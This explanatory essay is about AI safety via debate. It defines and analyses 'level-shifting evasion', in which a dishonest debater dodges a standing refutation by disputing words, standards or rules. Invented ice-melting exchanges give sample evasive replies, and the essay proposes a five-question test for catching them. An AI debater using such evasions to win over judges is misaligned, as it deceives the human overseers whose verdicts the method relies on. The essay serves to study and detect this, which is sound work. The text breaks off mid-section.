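# Detecting level-shifting evasion by AI debaters under human judging

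## How AI debate works and what it means to change the level

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors. A common way to train a model is to have people rate its outputs and to reward the outputs they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. They often can't when the work is a long proof or a large body of code, and the model can then earn its reward with an answer that only looks right. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't reliably judge scalable oversight. Debate gives the judge some help by adding a second system, as capable as the first, that earns its reward by finding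 what is wrong with the first one's answer.

In the simplest version of the game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who told you the most useful true thing". The payoff is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

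Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice says the judge should go to Alaska, and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. All the considerations for and against each place form a tree of points and counterpoints that is far too big to read, and the debate follows only one path down it. But because each debater chooses the branch on its own turns, a path picked by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game of Go between professionals and make a fair guess at who is better.

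In a mathematical version of debate, the judge is a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A judge working alone on a question q can only compute H(q). With one debater, the judge accepts if there is some argument x with H(q, x) = 1. With an opponent, x has to survive every possible reply y, meaning there must be an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for all y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, best play by both sides gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't promise that people will behave like H.

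They do rely on the empirical claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, and systems that practise against copies of themselves should become more honest. Experimenters often test the claim by assigning the sides in advance. The honest debater truthfully defends the correct answer, the dishonest debater defends a wrong one, and the experimenters count how often the judge picks the correct answer.

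Debate is primarily a training method, and recent work differs a little from the 2018 sketch. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play two roles: a solver that answers a mathematics problem and a critic that attacks the solution. A weaker AI model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes it receives, and the critic's is 1 − r. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that at deployment they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest. They envision people writing the rules and auditing the results, while AI judges do the daily work. The theory still relies on human judgment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets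 out what a developer would have to show to rest a safety argument on debate, and one of its key assumptions is that human verdicts, real or simulated, reward correct answers reliably enough.

### Why a refutation has to count

In the formula above, a false claim x loses because some reply y makes the judge H output 0. If the judge reads a sound reply and outputs 1 anyway, x wins however easy it was to refute, and training reinforces the moves that led to the win. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) states that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

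How often does the judge have to recognise it? A team at OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019, with human debaters standing in for AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, their account of that work, give a threshold: honesty is the best policy if, against every dishonest strategy, the judge prefers the honest debater more than half the time. The word "every" makes this demanding. Take some invented numbers. A refutation decides 80 debates in 100 when the dishonest debater stays on the point, and 45 in 100 when it changes the subject. The average might look respectable, but training doesn't settle on the average. It finds the strategy that pays, and here changing the subject pays. (The team itself aimed higher than half, at judges who pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.)

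According to Barnes and colleagues, a key requirement of debate is that the honest debater can focus on the flawed part of an argument and that the verdict then depends on that part. Their early free-form debates often failed to meet this requirement because the dishonest debater could avoid discussing the flaw.

Two rules in the 2018 design depend on the same requirement. The first is that one exposed flaw is supposed to be enough to lose, even if the debater gave several arguments and the others still look good. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers are penalized for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find their rule unnatural and keep believing the more moving argument after another has been refuted. The second rule is that a debater who switches arguments is supposed to lose. If Alice had answered the case for Bali with "Wait, no…Hawaii!",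 Bob should win, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

An experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" gives some idea of how much it matters that a liar can't change its story. Two AI agents each claimed that a handwritten digit was a particular number, then took turns revealing single pixels to an AI judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest agent won 74.4%. With four pixels the gap was wider, 85.2% against 59.7%. The experiment involved no language and no human judge, so it is indirect evidence, but the effect is in the expected direction.

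In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates on code and logic problems before AI judges and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance. Rebuttals made the verdict neither better nor worse. People may judge differently, but a person who judges this way will barely notice whether a debater answers a refutation or evades it.

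### Two levels of dispute

The ground level of a debate is the part about the question the judge must decide. The meta-level is the part about the debate itself: whether the question is well posed, what its words mean, which standard of proof applies, what the rules allow, and how the participants are behaving. These terms come from argumentation theory. Krabbe's *Metadialogues* (2002) defines a metadialogue as a dialogue about a dialogue, and calls any other dialogue a ground level dialogue. Finocchiaro's *Metadialogues And Meta-Arguments* (2006) similarly distinguishes arguments about arguments from all other arguments.

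Debaters have long moved between levels. One of Krabbe's examples comes from Plato's *Euthydemus*, where Socrates asks the sophist Dionysodorus a question. Dionysodorus sees a refutation coming and insists that Socrates answer instead. They then argue about who should ask the questions. Socrates gives in, with some irony, and his question goes unanswered.

The exact boundary of the ground level is debatable. Disputes about speaking time clearly belong on the meta-level and requests for evidence on the ground level, but disputes about words are harder to place. The philosopher Charles Hamblin treated a charge of equivocation (using one word in two senses) as a point of order, which would put it on the meta-level. Krabbe's rules leave questions about meaning and ambiguity on the ground level. Hamblin's choice is more convenient for AI debate, because a dispute over a word can take up as much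 of a short transcript as a dispute over procedure.

A level shift is any move from the ground level to the meta-level, fair or not. Many are fair, since some questions really are badly posed. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that a question is too hard to settle. For example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob can refute this by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. If judges rewarded such claims without supporting arguments, every losing debater would make them, and the debates would be useless.

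To define the unfair kind, we need the term "standing refutation", which means a specific objection that would defeat a claim if correct, and that the claim's defender has neither answered nor conceded. A refutation can be standing even if it later turns out to be mistaken. Barnes and colleagues use "standing objections" in much the same sense, and under their rules a debater must either concede an objection or challenge it.

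Level-shifting evasion is a level shift that takes the place of an answer to a standing refutation and leaves the refuted claim in use. A debater who questions a word but also answers the objection or drops the claim hasn't evaded anything. The move also differs from Alice's jump to Hawaii, where the judge can see the old answer disappear, because after a level shift the old answer stays in the transcript and looks undamaged while the debaters discuss something else. A reader who commented on the post by Barnes and colleagues predicted a version of this, in which a debater caught on a particular point would start arguing that the point was irrelevant.

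### A constructed example: ice with an air bubble

The exchange in this example is invented, but Barnes and colleagues used the question, which comes from Lewis Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. If a piece of ice with a large air bubble inside it floats in water and then melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same?

The water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and melting doesn't change the weight of the ice, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. Jefferson Lab's *Here's a Question!* and the University of Illinois' *Floating Ice* (2007) both explain ordinary ice cubes this way. A bubble makes the ice ride higher but adds almost no weight. Physics Forums user neorich reports that Epstein's book gives the same answer for ice with a bubble, but objects that air also has weight, so the level should drop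 slightly. Strictly speaking, the objection is reasonable, but ten cubic centimetres of air weigh about a hundredth of a gram, and the example ignores it.

The dishonest debater has claimed that the water level rises because the ice sinks lower once the air escapes, and so displaces more water. The honest debater replies that the ice weighs 90 grams, so while it floats it displaces 90 grams of water, which is 90 cubic centimetres. When it melts, it becomes 90 grams of water, which has the same volume, so the level does not change. This refutation now stands, and the dishonest debater has the next turn.

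The dishonest debater could answer, "Ninety grams of ice take up about 98 cubic centimetres, so melting adds 98 to the glass, not 90." This is wrong, because ice shrinks as it melts, but it is still an answer because it disputes the number in one step of the refutation. The honest debater can reply that 90 grams of water fill 90 cubic centimetres whatever volume they had as ice, which leaves the judge with a small claim to check. Debate is supposed to produce bad answers of this kind from a debater with a bad case.

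The debater could concede: "The meltwater fills the space the ice had taken up. I withdraw the claim that the level rises." Conceding loses the debate under a zero-sum reward, so a debater trained to win is unlikely to do it often.

Or it could evade by replying, "The real issue is what 'displacement' means. Is it the ice alone, or the ice with its air? Is it a volume or a weight? Until my opponent tells us, these figures prove nothing, and the level still rises as the ice sinks." The debater has not answered the figures of 90 and 90, but in the last clause it again asserts that the level rises.

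The third reply is hard to judge because its complaint is partly valid. In the debates of Barnes and colleagues, "displacement" was ambiguous in these same ways, and people were confused by it. But this refutation doesn't depend on the word. The honest debater can say that the floating ice pushes aside 90 grams of water and then melts into 90 grams of water, without mentioning displacement, and no definition of the term makes the level rise. The judge may not see this, and the honest debater has only a few short statements left. Spending one on definitions draws attention away from the refutation, but repeating the refutation can look like dodging a fair question about words.

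### How much is known about the move

"Level-shifting evasion" is a working label, not an established term, and no published study appears to have measured how often human judges miss this move. A debater that repeatedly won with it would be judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Researchers have studied judge hacking in general a good deal. The two most recent large experiments with human judges, both from October 2026, examine closely related questions but not this one.

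Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used a manipulative style of argument. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. The four styles tested were anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon and sheer length. None of these is a level shift, although the fallacies included straw men and begging the question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worked with 507 human participants and told the AI debaters to keep to one coherent line of reasoning throughout, partly to stop them from exploiting ambiguous language. This was sensible for their study, but it probably also suppressed level-shifting.

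## Telling a fair objection from an evasion

Many level shifts are fair, so a judge can't penalize them all. To tell a fair objection from an evasion, the judge needs some idea of what debaters owe each other. Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed from the 1980s onwards, offers a detailed account of these obligations. It defines a fallacy as a breach of the rules for resolving a disagreement, so a move can be a fallacy without containing faulty logic if it keeps the discussion from reaching a resolution.

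### The stages and rules of a critical discussion

The theory describes an ideal exchange, the critical discussion, in which two parties resolve a disagreement on its merits. One party defends a standpoint and the other doubts or attacks it. Van Eemeren and Garssen write in *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* that the parties have resolved the disagreement only when the defender gives up the standpoint or the critic gives up the doubt. In an AI debate, each side has its own standpoint, so each is both a defender and a critic.

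*The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) divides the exchange into four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties find out what they disagree about. In the opening stage, they establish their starting points. In the argumentation stage, they defend and attack the standpoints, and in the concluding stage they determine how far they have resolved the disagreement. In the debate about melting ice, the confrontation stage is when one debater answers that the water level rises and the other that it stays the same. An opening stage would settle that the water is fresh and that the weight of the air in the bubble doesn't count. The figures of 90 grams and 90 cubic centimetres belong to the argumentation stage. The debate departs from the model mainly in the concluding stage, because a judge draws the conclusion instead of the debaters.

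The parties must also follow ten rules. Their wording has changed a little over the years, and in van Eemeren's version of 2018 they amount to this:

1. Freedom: neither party may stop the other from stating a standpoint or questioning one.
2. Obligation to defend: a party that states a standpoint must defend it on request.
3. Standpoint: an attack must concern a standpoint that the other party really put forward.
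4. Relevance: a party must defend a standpoint with arguments, and the arguments must bear on it.
5. Unexpressed premises: a party may not invent unstated premises for the other side or disown its own.
6. Starting points: a party may not pretend that the two sides agreed on something, or deny it when they did.
7. Validity: reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid.
8. Argument schemes: other reasoning must follow a suitable pattern, such as an appeal to an expert, and apply it correctly.
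9. Conclusion: after a failed defence the defender drops the standpoint, and after a successful one the critic drops the doubt.
10. Language use: the parties must speak clearly and may not deliberately misread each other.

Any breach of the rules is a fallacy, whichever party commits it and at whatever stage. A level-shifting evasion can breach several rules at once. The clearest example is the obligation to defend, under which debaters "may not refuse to defend this standpoint when requested to do so". The dishonest debater in the ice example never openly refuses, but it makes its defence conditional on a definition ("Until my opponent tells us, these figures prove nothing"), which has the same effect. According to Van Eemeren and Garssen, a related fallacy, making a standpoint immune to criticism, had no name before pragma-dialectics.

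The debater also breaks the relevance rule if it offers the confusion over "displacement" as support for its answer, since confusion about a word is not evidence that the water level rises. It breaks the rule on starting points if it earlier accepted the word's meaning and now denies having done so. When it repeats that the level rises without answering the refutation, its defence is at best inconclusive, so it breaks the rule on conclusions: "Inconclusive defences of standpoints may not lead to maintaining these standpoints".

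A debater can appeal to the rule on language, even when evading, by complaining that the honest debater's wording is unclear. The complaint is legitimate if the wording really is unclear, but a debater who pretends to be confused when the wording is clear enough breaks the same rule, which also forbids deliberate misreading. The judge can't tell which has happened from the rule alone and has to check whether anything in the refutation depends on the disputed word.

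### When it is fair to go back to the opening stage

In the ideal model, debaters never need to return to the opening stage, because they settled everything there. Real discussions often leave that stage implicit, as van Eemeren and Garssen tell their students, and AI debaters usually state their answers and start arguing. *Metadialogues* lists what the parties would otherwise have agreed on. They would have agreed to resolve the dispute by discussion and to persuade each other rather than, for instance, bargain. They would also have agreed on which rules to follow, who plays which role, which patterns of argument are acceptable, and which premises they share. If two debaters never settled one of these points and it starts to matter, either can fairly bring it up.

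For example, nobody in the ice debate said that the water was fresh. Sea water is denser, so 90 grams of floating ice displaces only about 88 cubic centimetres of it. The ice then melts into 90 cubic centimetres of fresh water, and the level rises slightly. A debater that answers the refutation with "The kind of water wasn't specified, and in sea water the level rises" has a good reason to return to the opening stage. The judge may well reply that "water" in a puzzle means fresh water, but the debater has addressed the figures.

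Asking the critic a question can be fair too. In an example from *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011), Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks if he is sure. Instead of giving evidence, Bruce asks why she doubts the investigations. Van Laar and Krabbe don't think he is evading his burden of proof, since her answer could show what he and Wilma have to sort out first. But he still has that burden after she answers. In a similar case, where the parties have argued about whether a challenge was legitimate, van Laar and Krabbe want the defender to return to the ground level and continue from where the discussion stopped.

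Whether a debater may reopen a point, and how much justification that requires, depends on the point's status. Van Laar and Krabbe call a premise a fixed concession if both sides have agreed to keep it throughout, like the axioms in a mathematical discussion, and nobody may reopen it. A presumption is a premise that the parties take for granted but can withdraw. For example, Wilma may question the presumption that all life needs phosphorus, but if Bruce asks, she has to explain her doubt and show that it is appropriate, perhaps by citing evidence that some microbes use arsenic instead. A free concession is a point that a party let pass earlier and can withdraw without arguing for the right to do so.

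The same distinctions limit what a debater can say against a refutation. The debater may always ask the critic to explain, but may ask the critic to prove a right to object only if the objection contradicts a presumption. Otherwise, van Laar and Krabbe treat that demand as a way of shifting the burden of proof. So a debater that replies "You aren't entitled to raise the weight of the ice" needs to point to something in the debate that ruled that objection out.

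### Five targets of a level shift

Krabbe and van Laar, in *About the Ways of Criticism*, sort criticism partly by its focus, which can be the content of a statement, its wording, the person who made it or the situation. An adapted list of five targets is more useful for AI debate: the question, the words, the standard or framework, the opponent's conduct, and the verdict. The list and the examples in the table, which all come from the ice debate, are proposals. The evasive replies all follow the refutation that the ice displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water and melts into 90. The fair replies answer various objections.

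| Target | A fair case | An evasive case |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "It doesn't say fresh water. In sea water, 90 grams is only 88 cubic centimetres, so the level rises." | "It doesn't give the shape of the ice, so your figures can't settle anything. The level rises." |
| The words | "You measure displacement by weight in one step and by volume in the next, and you haven't connected them." | "We can't go on until you define displacement. The level rises." |
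| The standard | "You say that the lost weight of the air lowers the level. That is a hundredth of a cubic centimetre, and the question is about a change that someone could see." | "Arithmetic can't refute me. Only a laboratory measurement could. The level rises." |
| The opponent's conduct | "You quote me as saying that the ice sinks to the bottom. I said that it floats lower, and your objection doesn't apply to that." | "You keep repeating numbers to wear the judge down. The level rises." |
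| The verdict | "You say that I conceded the debate. I conceded that ice shrinks when it melts, which doesn't settle the level." | "We still disagree, so the judge can't rule against me. The level rises." |

Criticism of an opponent's conduct is sometimes relevant, despite its bad name. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) point out in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that a lawyer may reasonably tell a court that a witness shares an interest with the defendant. In an AI debate, conduct matters most where the judge has to take a debater's word for something. If a debater has invented one quotation from a text that the judge can't see, the judge has a reason to doubt its other quotations. But the judge can check that 90 equals 90 without trusting anyone, so the honest debater's manners are irrelevant to that claim.

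A debater can also fairly argue about the verdict when its opponent overstates what a failure proves. If one side fails to prove that the level stays the same, it doesn't follow that the level rises, and van Eemeren and Garssen say that inference breaks the rule on conclusions. A debater is evading when it claims that nobody has refuted it merely because there is still disagreement, which it can prolong as long as it likes.

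### Which criticism belongs to the ground level?

In *Fallacies* (1970), Hamblin divided the contributions to a discussion into topic points, which concern its subject, and points of order, which concern whether a move is allowed. At a meeting, a member who says that the budget is too high makes a topic point, and a member who says that the vote came too early raises a point of order. Hamblin treated charges of equivocation as points of order because he thought we have to understand what it means to accuse someone of equivocation before we can understand equivocation itself.

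Krabbe (1999), in *Profiles of Dialogue*, describes how the roles reverse when a critic charges a speaker with a fallacy. Until then the critic could simply ask for reasons, but now it must defend a claim of its own, and the speaker may ask what exactly is wrong. A debater that responds to a refutation with "You're equivocating" must therefore explain to the judge where the meaning changes.

Only some criticisms are accusations, which raises what Krabbe calls the demarcation problem of deciding which criticisms belong to the ground level and which to the meta-level. In his example, Peter argues that the fine skating weather will hold because the almanac says so. If Olga asks "Where?", she doubts his premise. If she asks "So what?", she accepts the premise but doubts that it supports the conclusion. If she says that the radio has announced a storm, she gives a counterargument. These three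 replies are all on the ground level. If she says "That's no way to argue!", she moves to the meta-level, because she is claiming that his argument is inadmissible and that he must withdraw it.

Krabbe and van Laar separate ground-level moves from meta-level ones by how directly a move contributes to the case for or against a standpoint. A request for clarification is ground-level because the answer becomes part of the argument, while a charge of rule-breaking is meta-level. They admit that the border is hard to draw, and their measure has some odd results. If a critic says "I doubt that you will manage to convince me of that", the remark is meta-level because it is about the other party's chances of success, although the critic might have expressed much the same doubt with a ground-level "Why?"

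Evasion is harder to detect because a debater can change the level of its reply by rephrasing it. To avoid answering a refutation, it can charge that "Your use of 'displacement' is illegitimate" or politely ask "What do you mean by 'displacement'?" If only the charge counted as a level shift, a debater in training would soon learn to ask the question instead. This is a further reason to count any dispute over words as a level shift, and then judge its fairness by what happens to the refutation.

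### A test in five questions

A judge or a researcher can apply the following proposed test to a level shift. It draws on the rules and the account of legitimate returns, and nobody appears to have tried it on AI debates.

1. Is there a standing refutation? If not, the debater has nothing to evade, and at worst it is wasting time.
2. Would the meta-level point, if true, defeat the refutation and leave the debater's own claim intact? If so, it is an answer, even if it turns out to be a bad one.
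3. Could the debater have raised the point earlier? If so, the delay is a reason for suspicion.
4. Does the debater still rely on the refuted claim? If it has withdrawn the claim, or narrowed it enough to escape the refutation, it isn't evading.
5. Does the debater return to the refutation? If it later answers or concedes, it has only made a detour.

A level shift is an evasion when a refutation stands, the point raised by the shift wouldn't defeat it, and the debater keeps relying on the refuted claim without returning to the refutation. The timing of the point is only supporting evidence. An ambiguous word can be harmless for several turns until an opponent's argument depends on it, and a late complaint is then reasonable.

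The words "if true" let the judge assume that "displacement" is ambiguous and check whether that weakens the refutation, without deciding whether the word really is ambiguous. In an example from Krabbe's *Profiles of Dialogue*, Peter argues that the skating weather will hold because the almanac is right, and that the almanac is right because the skating weather is fine today. Olga objects that "right" is ambiguous. If it means "sometimes right", the almanac may be wrong about tomorrow. If it means "always right", one fine day doesn't prove it. Whichever meaning Peter picks, one of his two steps fails, so the ambiguity defeats his argument. In the ice debate, the dishonest debater lists several meanings of "displacement" but can't name a step in the refutation that fails under any of them.

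The requirement that the debater's own claim survive the objection is meant for very sweeping objections. If the question is meaningless, every refutation in the debate fails, but so does the claim that the level rises. A debater can argue that the question is meaningless or that the level rises, but if it argues both, it is using the first point to protect the second from criticism.

The test gives a clear result for the evasive reply in the ice example. The refutation stands under any definition of "displacement". The debater could have raised the matter earlier, since it used the word "displaces" itself when it first explained why the level rises, and it still relies on the claim. The only question left open until its next turn is whether it will return, and if it has no more turns, the answer is no.

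### Hard cases

Suppose the honest debater faces an ill-posed question. It has argued that the water level stays the same, and its opponent objects that in sea water the level rises by about two cubic centimetres. The honest debater replies, "The question doesn't say which kind of water. In fresh water the level stays the same, and in sea water it rises." This reply is fair because it narrows the debater's claim to fresh water, where the refutation doesn't apply. It may still look suspicious, because the debater shifts levels straight after a refutation, with a point it could have made at the start. If the debater had added "so the level stays the same in any water", it would have been evading, even though its original answer is the one in the book, because the test applies to the move rather than the answer.

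The debate format can push an honest debater towards this failure. If the judge must choose between "rises" and "stays the same", a debater that admits the answer depends on the water may lose to one that doesn't. Debates on questions that might be ill-posed probably need a third option, that the question has no answer. A debater that chose this option at the outset could argue for it without changing the subject.

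A refutation can also come as a question that assumes too much. The traditional example is "Have you stopped beating your spouse?", to which both yes and no seem to admit the beating. Krabbe reports Douglas Walton's view that the question is unobjectionable if earlier answers have established that the person has a spouse and used to beat them. By the same reasoning, a debater may refuse a loaded question if it names the assumption it rejects and hasn't already accepted that assumption. If it accepted the assumption earlier in the debate, its refusal is an evasion.

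The hardest case is a refutation that really equivocates. The honest debater might have argued less carefully: "A floating object displaces as much water as there is of it. Melting leaves as much as there was. So the level stays the same." The dishonest debater replies, "As much by weight, or by volume? By volume both your premises are false, because part of the ice floats above the surface and ice shrinks when it melts. By weight they are true, but the level depends on volume, and you haven't said how you get from weight to volume."

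This reply is fair, even good, although it comes from the debater with the wrong answer. The debater names the step that fails under each meaning, as Olga did in her objection to the almanac. A judge is mistaken to mark the reply as an evasion because it comes from the losing side or because it is about words. The honest debater can repair the argument in one sentence by pointing out that equal weights of fresh water fill equal volumes. After that the refutation is sound, and the dishonest debater is evading if it asks about "as much" again. The same words can be fair in one turn and evasive in a later one, so a judge can't assess them without the turns in between.

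### Related fallacies

Several familiar fallacies resemble level-shifting evasion, and a single reply can combine them. A merely irrelevant reply can stay on the ground level. If the dishonest debater answers the refutation by explaining that ice floats because of its crystal structure, it says something true about ice but does not address the figures. A level shift is easier to excuse, because people often do have to agree on their terms before they can settle anything else.

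A straw man attacks a claim that the opponent never made, as when a debater says, "My opponent believes that melting changes nothing about the ice." But a debater can evade without misrepresenting anyone, by repeating the refutation word for word and then asking what the words mean.

Shifting the burden of proof is closer to level-shifting. In another of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter says that the skating weather will hold, Olga asks "Why?", and Peter replies "Why not?" Olga hasn't claimed that it won't hold, so she has nothing to prove, and if she asks "Why?" again, the exchange can repeat forever. In an AI debate both sides have claims to prove, so a debater may ask its opponent for reasons but must also give its own. The evasive demand for a definition in the ice debate shifts the burden of proof as well as the level of discussion, since it treats the claim that the water level rises as if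 it were established until the honest debater has explained itself.

Moving the goalposts means raising the standard of proof after someone has met it. If the dishonest debater asks for figures, receives them, and then says that only a laboratory measurement counts, it has moved the goalposts and shifted the debate from the claim to the standard of proof. This is easier to prove than other evasions because the transcript shows the earlier, lower standard. A debater can also retreat to a weaker version of its own claim and return to the stronger one later. That is ground-level ambiguity about the claim, and a debater can do it without mentioning the debate.

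### The objection that fallacy labels don't fit real arguments

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci doubt that we should sort arguments into fallacies. Their argument is a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If we define a fallacy strictly, so that every instance is clearly bad, we will find hardly any instances outside textbooks. If we loosen the definition until it covers real arguments, it will also cover many good ones. For example, someone who recovers after taking a homeopathic pill and credits the pill is reasoning badly, but someone who feels sick after eating a wild mushroom and blames the mushroom is reasoning well. The two arguments have the same form, and only background knowledge about pills and mushrooms distinguishes them. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, Boudry recalls asking students to look for fallacies. Most of the examples they found turned out not to be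 fallacies, and Boudry found few real ones either.

Boudry and colleagues argue that pragma-dialectics has the same problem. Its rules are for an ideal discussion in which both parties want to resolve a disagreement, and few real discussions are like that. Candidates in a televised presidential debate, for example, want to win votes. Most of what they say would be fallacious under these rules, even though it is reasonable given that goal. AI debaters are rewarded for winning over a judge, so they resemble candidates more than people trying to resolve a disagreement.

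This part of the objection has less force against AI debate than it first appears. Boudry and colleagues are troubled that it's hard to say what presidential debates are for. The designers of an AI debate decide that its purpose is to lead the judge to the correct answer, and they can adopt any rules that serve this purpose. It doesn't matter whether the debaters themselves want to resolve anything.

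The mushroom example is harder to answer. The question "What do you mean by 'displacement'?" is worded the same way whether it is fair or evasive, and a judge needs some physics to know which it is. The test above has the same problem, because the judge must work out whether the point would defeat the refutation. A judge can manage this for melting ice, but may not be able to for a refutation deep inside a long proof. The ice debate is also a constructed example of the kind that Boudry and colleagues distrust, and real transcripts may contain few evasions as clear.

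They also warn that a quick accusation of fallacy is often "a rhetorical gambit to evade whatever issue is at stake", as when creationists accuse biologists of straw men and appeals to authority. The warning applies directly to AI debate, because "You're evading the question" is also a remark about the opponent's conduct, and therefore a level shift. If judges learned to punish evasion, dishonest debaters would start accusing their opponents of it. The two central claims under dispute in *Playing Fallacy “Gotcha!”* (Boudry 2018), a reply to critics, are that clear fallacies are rare and that fallacy labels cause distraction.

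Aikin (2016), in *A Modest Defense of Fallacy Theory*, concedes to the Fallacy Fork that "vanishingly few actual arguments come in textbook fallacy form", but doesn't think this makes the vocabulary of fallacies useless. Words for judging people's actions, such as "negligence", also have unclear boundaries, and we still manage to use them. On this view, a charge of fallacy is an opening question, and the arguer has to supply the missing evidence, clarify a connection, or show by silence that there is nothing to supply.

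Boudry and colleagues suggest something similar but would drop the word "fallacy". They would ask anyone who attacks an arguer's character what else must be true for the attack to matter. The attacker may then explain the connection, deny having meant anything by the attack, or reveal that they had no argument.

Both sides would therefore probably accept the test as a source of questions for debaters, which is also the safer way to use it. The honest debater or the judge can ask, "Which step of the refutation fails if 'displacement' means volume?" A debater with a fair objection can name the step, while one without has to change the subject again, which is easier to notice the second time, or attack a sound step. Attacking a sound step returns the debate to the ground level, where the honest debater can refute the attack.

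## What debaters have done when refuted

The closest description of level shifts in front of human judges dates from 2019 and concerns human debaters. In OpenAI's early debates, two people took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. Barnes and colleagues found that when the honest debater pressed on a weak step, the dishonest one often ignored the question, pretended to misunderstand it, or replied that it wasn't specified well enough to answer. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections had been answered, and many debates turned into two people repeating their best points in slightly different words. The results were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate.

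### An exchange about ice of varying density

In one of these exchanges, the honest debater had just got the dishonest debater to agree about a simpler piece of ice. The honest debater then asked whether, if the ice's density varied from place to place, the water level would still stay the same after melting, "regardless of the variation". The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?", and asked whether the overall density stayed constant, then why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater didn't want to answer, feigned confusion to stall, and added the new question to gain control of the debate.

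Without that explanation, the reply looks like a reasonable request. Overall density can matter, because ice that was dense enough would sink. But the debate was about floating ice, for which only the total weight matters, wherever the dense parts are. The dishonest debater could have answered yes under either reading.

By the five-question test, though, this isn't level-shifting evasion, because the honest debater hadn't refuted anything yet and was still collecting the admissions a refutation would use. Like Dionysodorus in Plato's dialogue, the dishonest debater saw the refutation coming and changed the subject first. A judge could extend the test's first question to cover an unanswered question if a truthful answer would defeat the debater's claim. But the judge would then have to guess where the questioning was leading, and a debater could falsely claim that any question was about to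 win the debate.

A second habit, changing what a term meant depending on which step was attacked, was harder to expose. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the water would spill only if the total displaced by the ice and air together increased, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the honest debater attacked the claim that displacement increases, and the ice and air together if the honest debater attacked the step from there to the spill.

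Each reply looks like an answer on its own, since the clarification defeats the objection it responds to. The test catches the move only if the judge also asks whether the debater's own claim survives. The claim fails because no single meaning of "the iceberg" supports both steps. The honest debater has to explain this in very few words to a judge who is new to the physics, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. They responded with stricter rules that hold debaters to their claims.

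The complaint about the question was sometimes right. While working out arguments for the dishonest side, the team discovered that the people who chose the questions hadn't noticed that several promising ones were underspecified, with a reasonable case for a different answer.

An honest debater may also need to change the level of the argument. Barnes and colleagues describe dishonest arguments that divide up a problem in the wrong way and then make claims that are individually true but misleading together. Because there is no false claim to attack, the honest debater has to dispute the whole framework, which is fair if they can show where it goes wrong. But the team's impression was that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the other side's framework than when they could build their own case.

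Barnes and colleagues give no counts for any of this, and the people they assigned to the dishonest side knew they were defending a wrong answer. The debates are direct evidence that skilled human debaters find these moves and that the moves can work on human judges. They don't show whether an AI system would learn the same moves from being rewarded for winning.

### The DeepMind experiment

For that we have to turn to experiments with AI judges. The most detailed is an August 2026 study at Google DeepMind, in which Kenton and colleagues trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to be both solver and critic. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers kept unchanged throughout. Working alone, the judge solved about two-thirds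 of the problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it. Every problem had a reference answer, but in the debate runs the researchers used these answers only for measurement, not to set the reward.

They compared three formats, named for the order in which Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, speak. In format A, the solver writes a solution and the judge votes. In AB, the critic responds before the vote. In ABA, the solver then gets a rebuttal. In every format, the judge decides whether the final answer in the original solution is correct, so correcting a mistake in the rebuttal can't help the solver. The rebuttal prompt doesn't mention conceding either: "Try your hardest to argue against Bob's critique of your solution."

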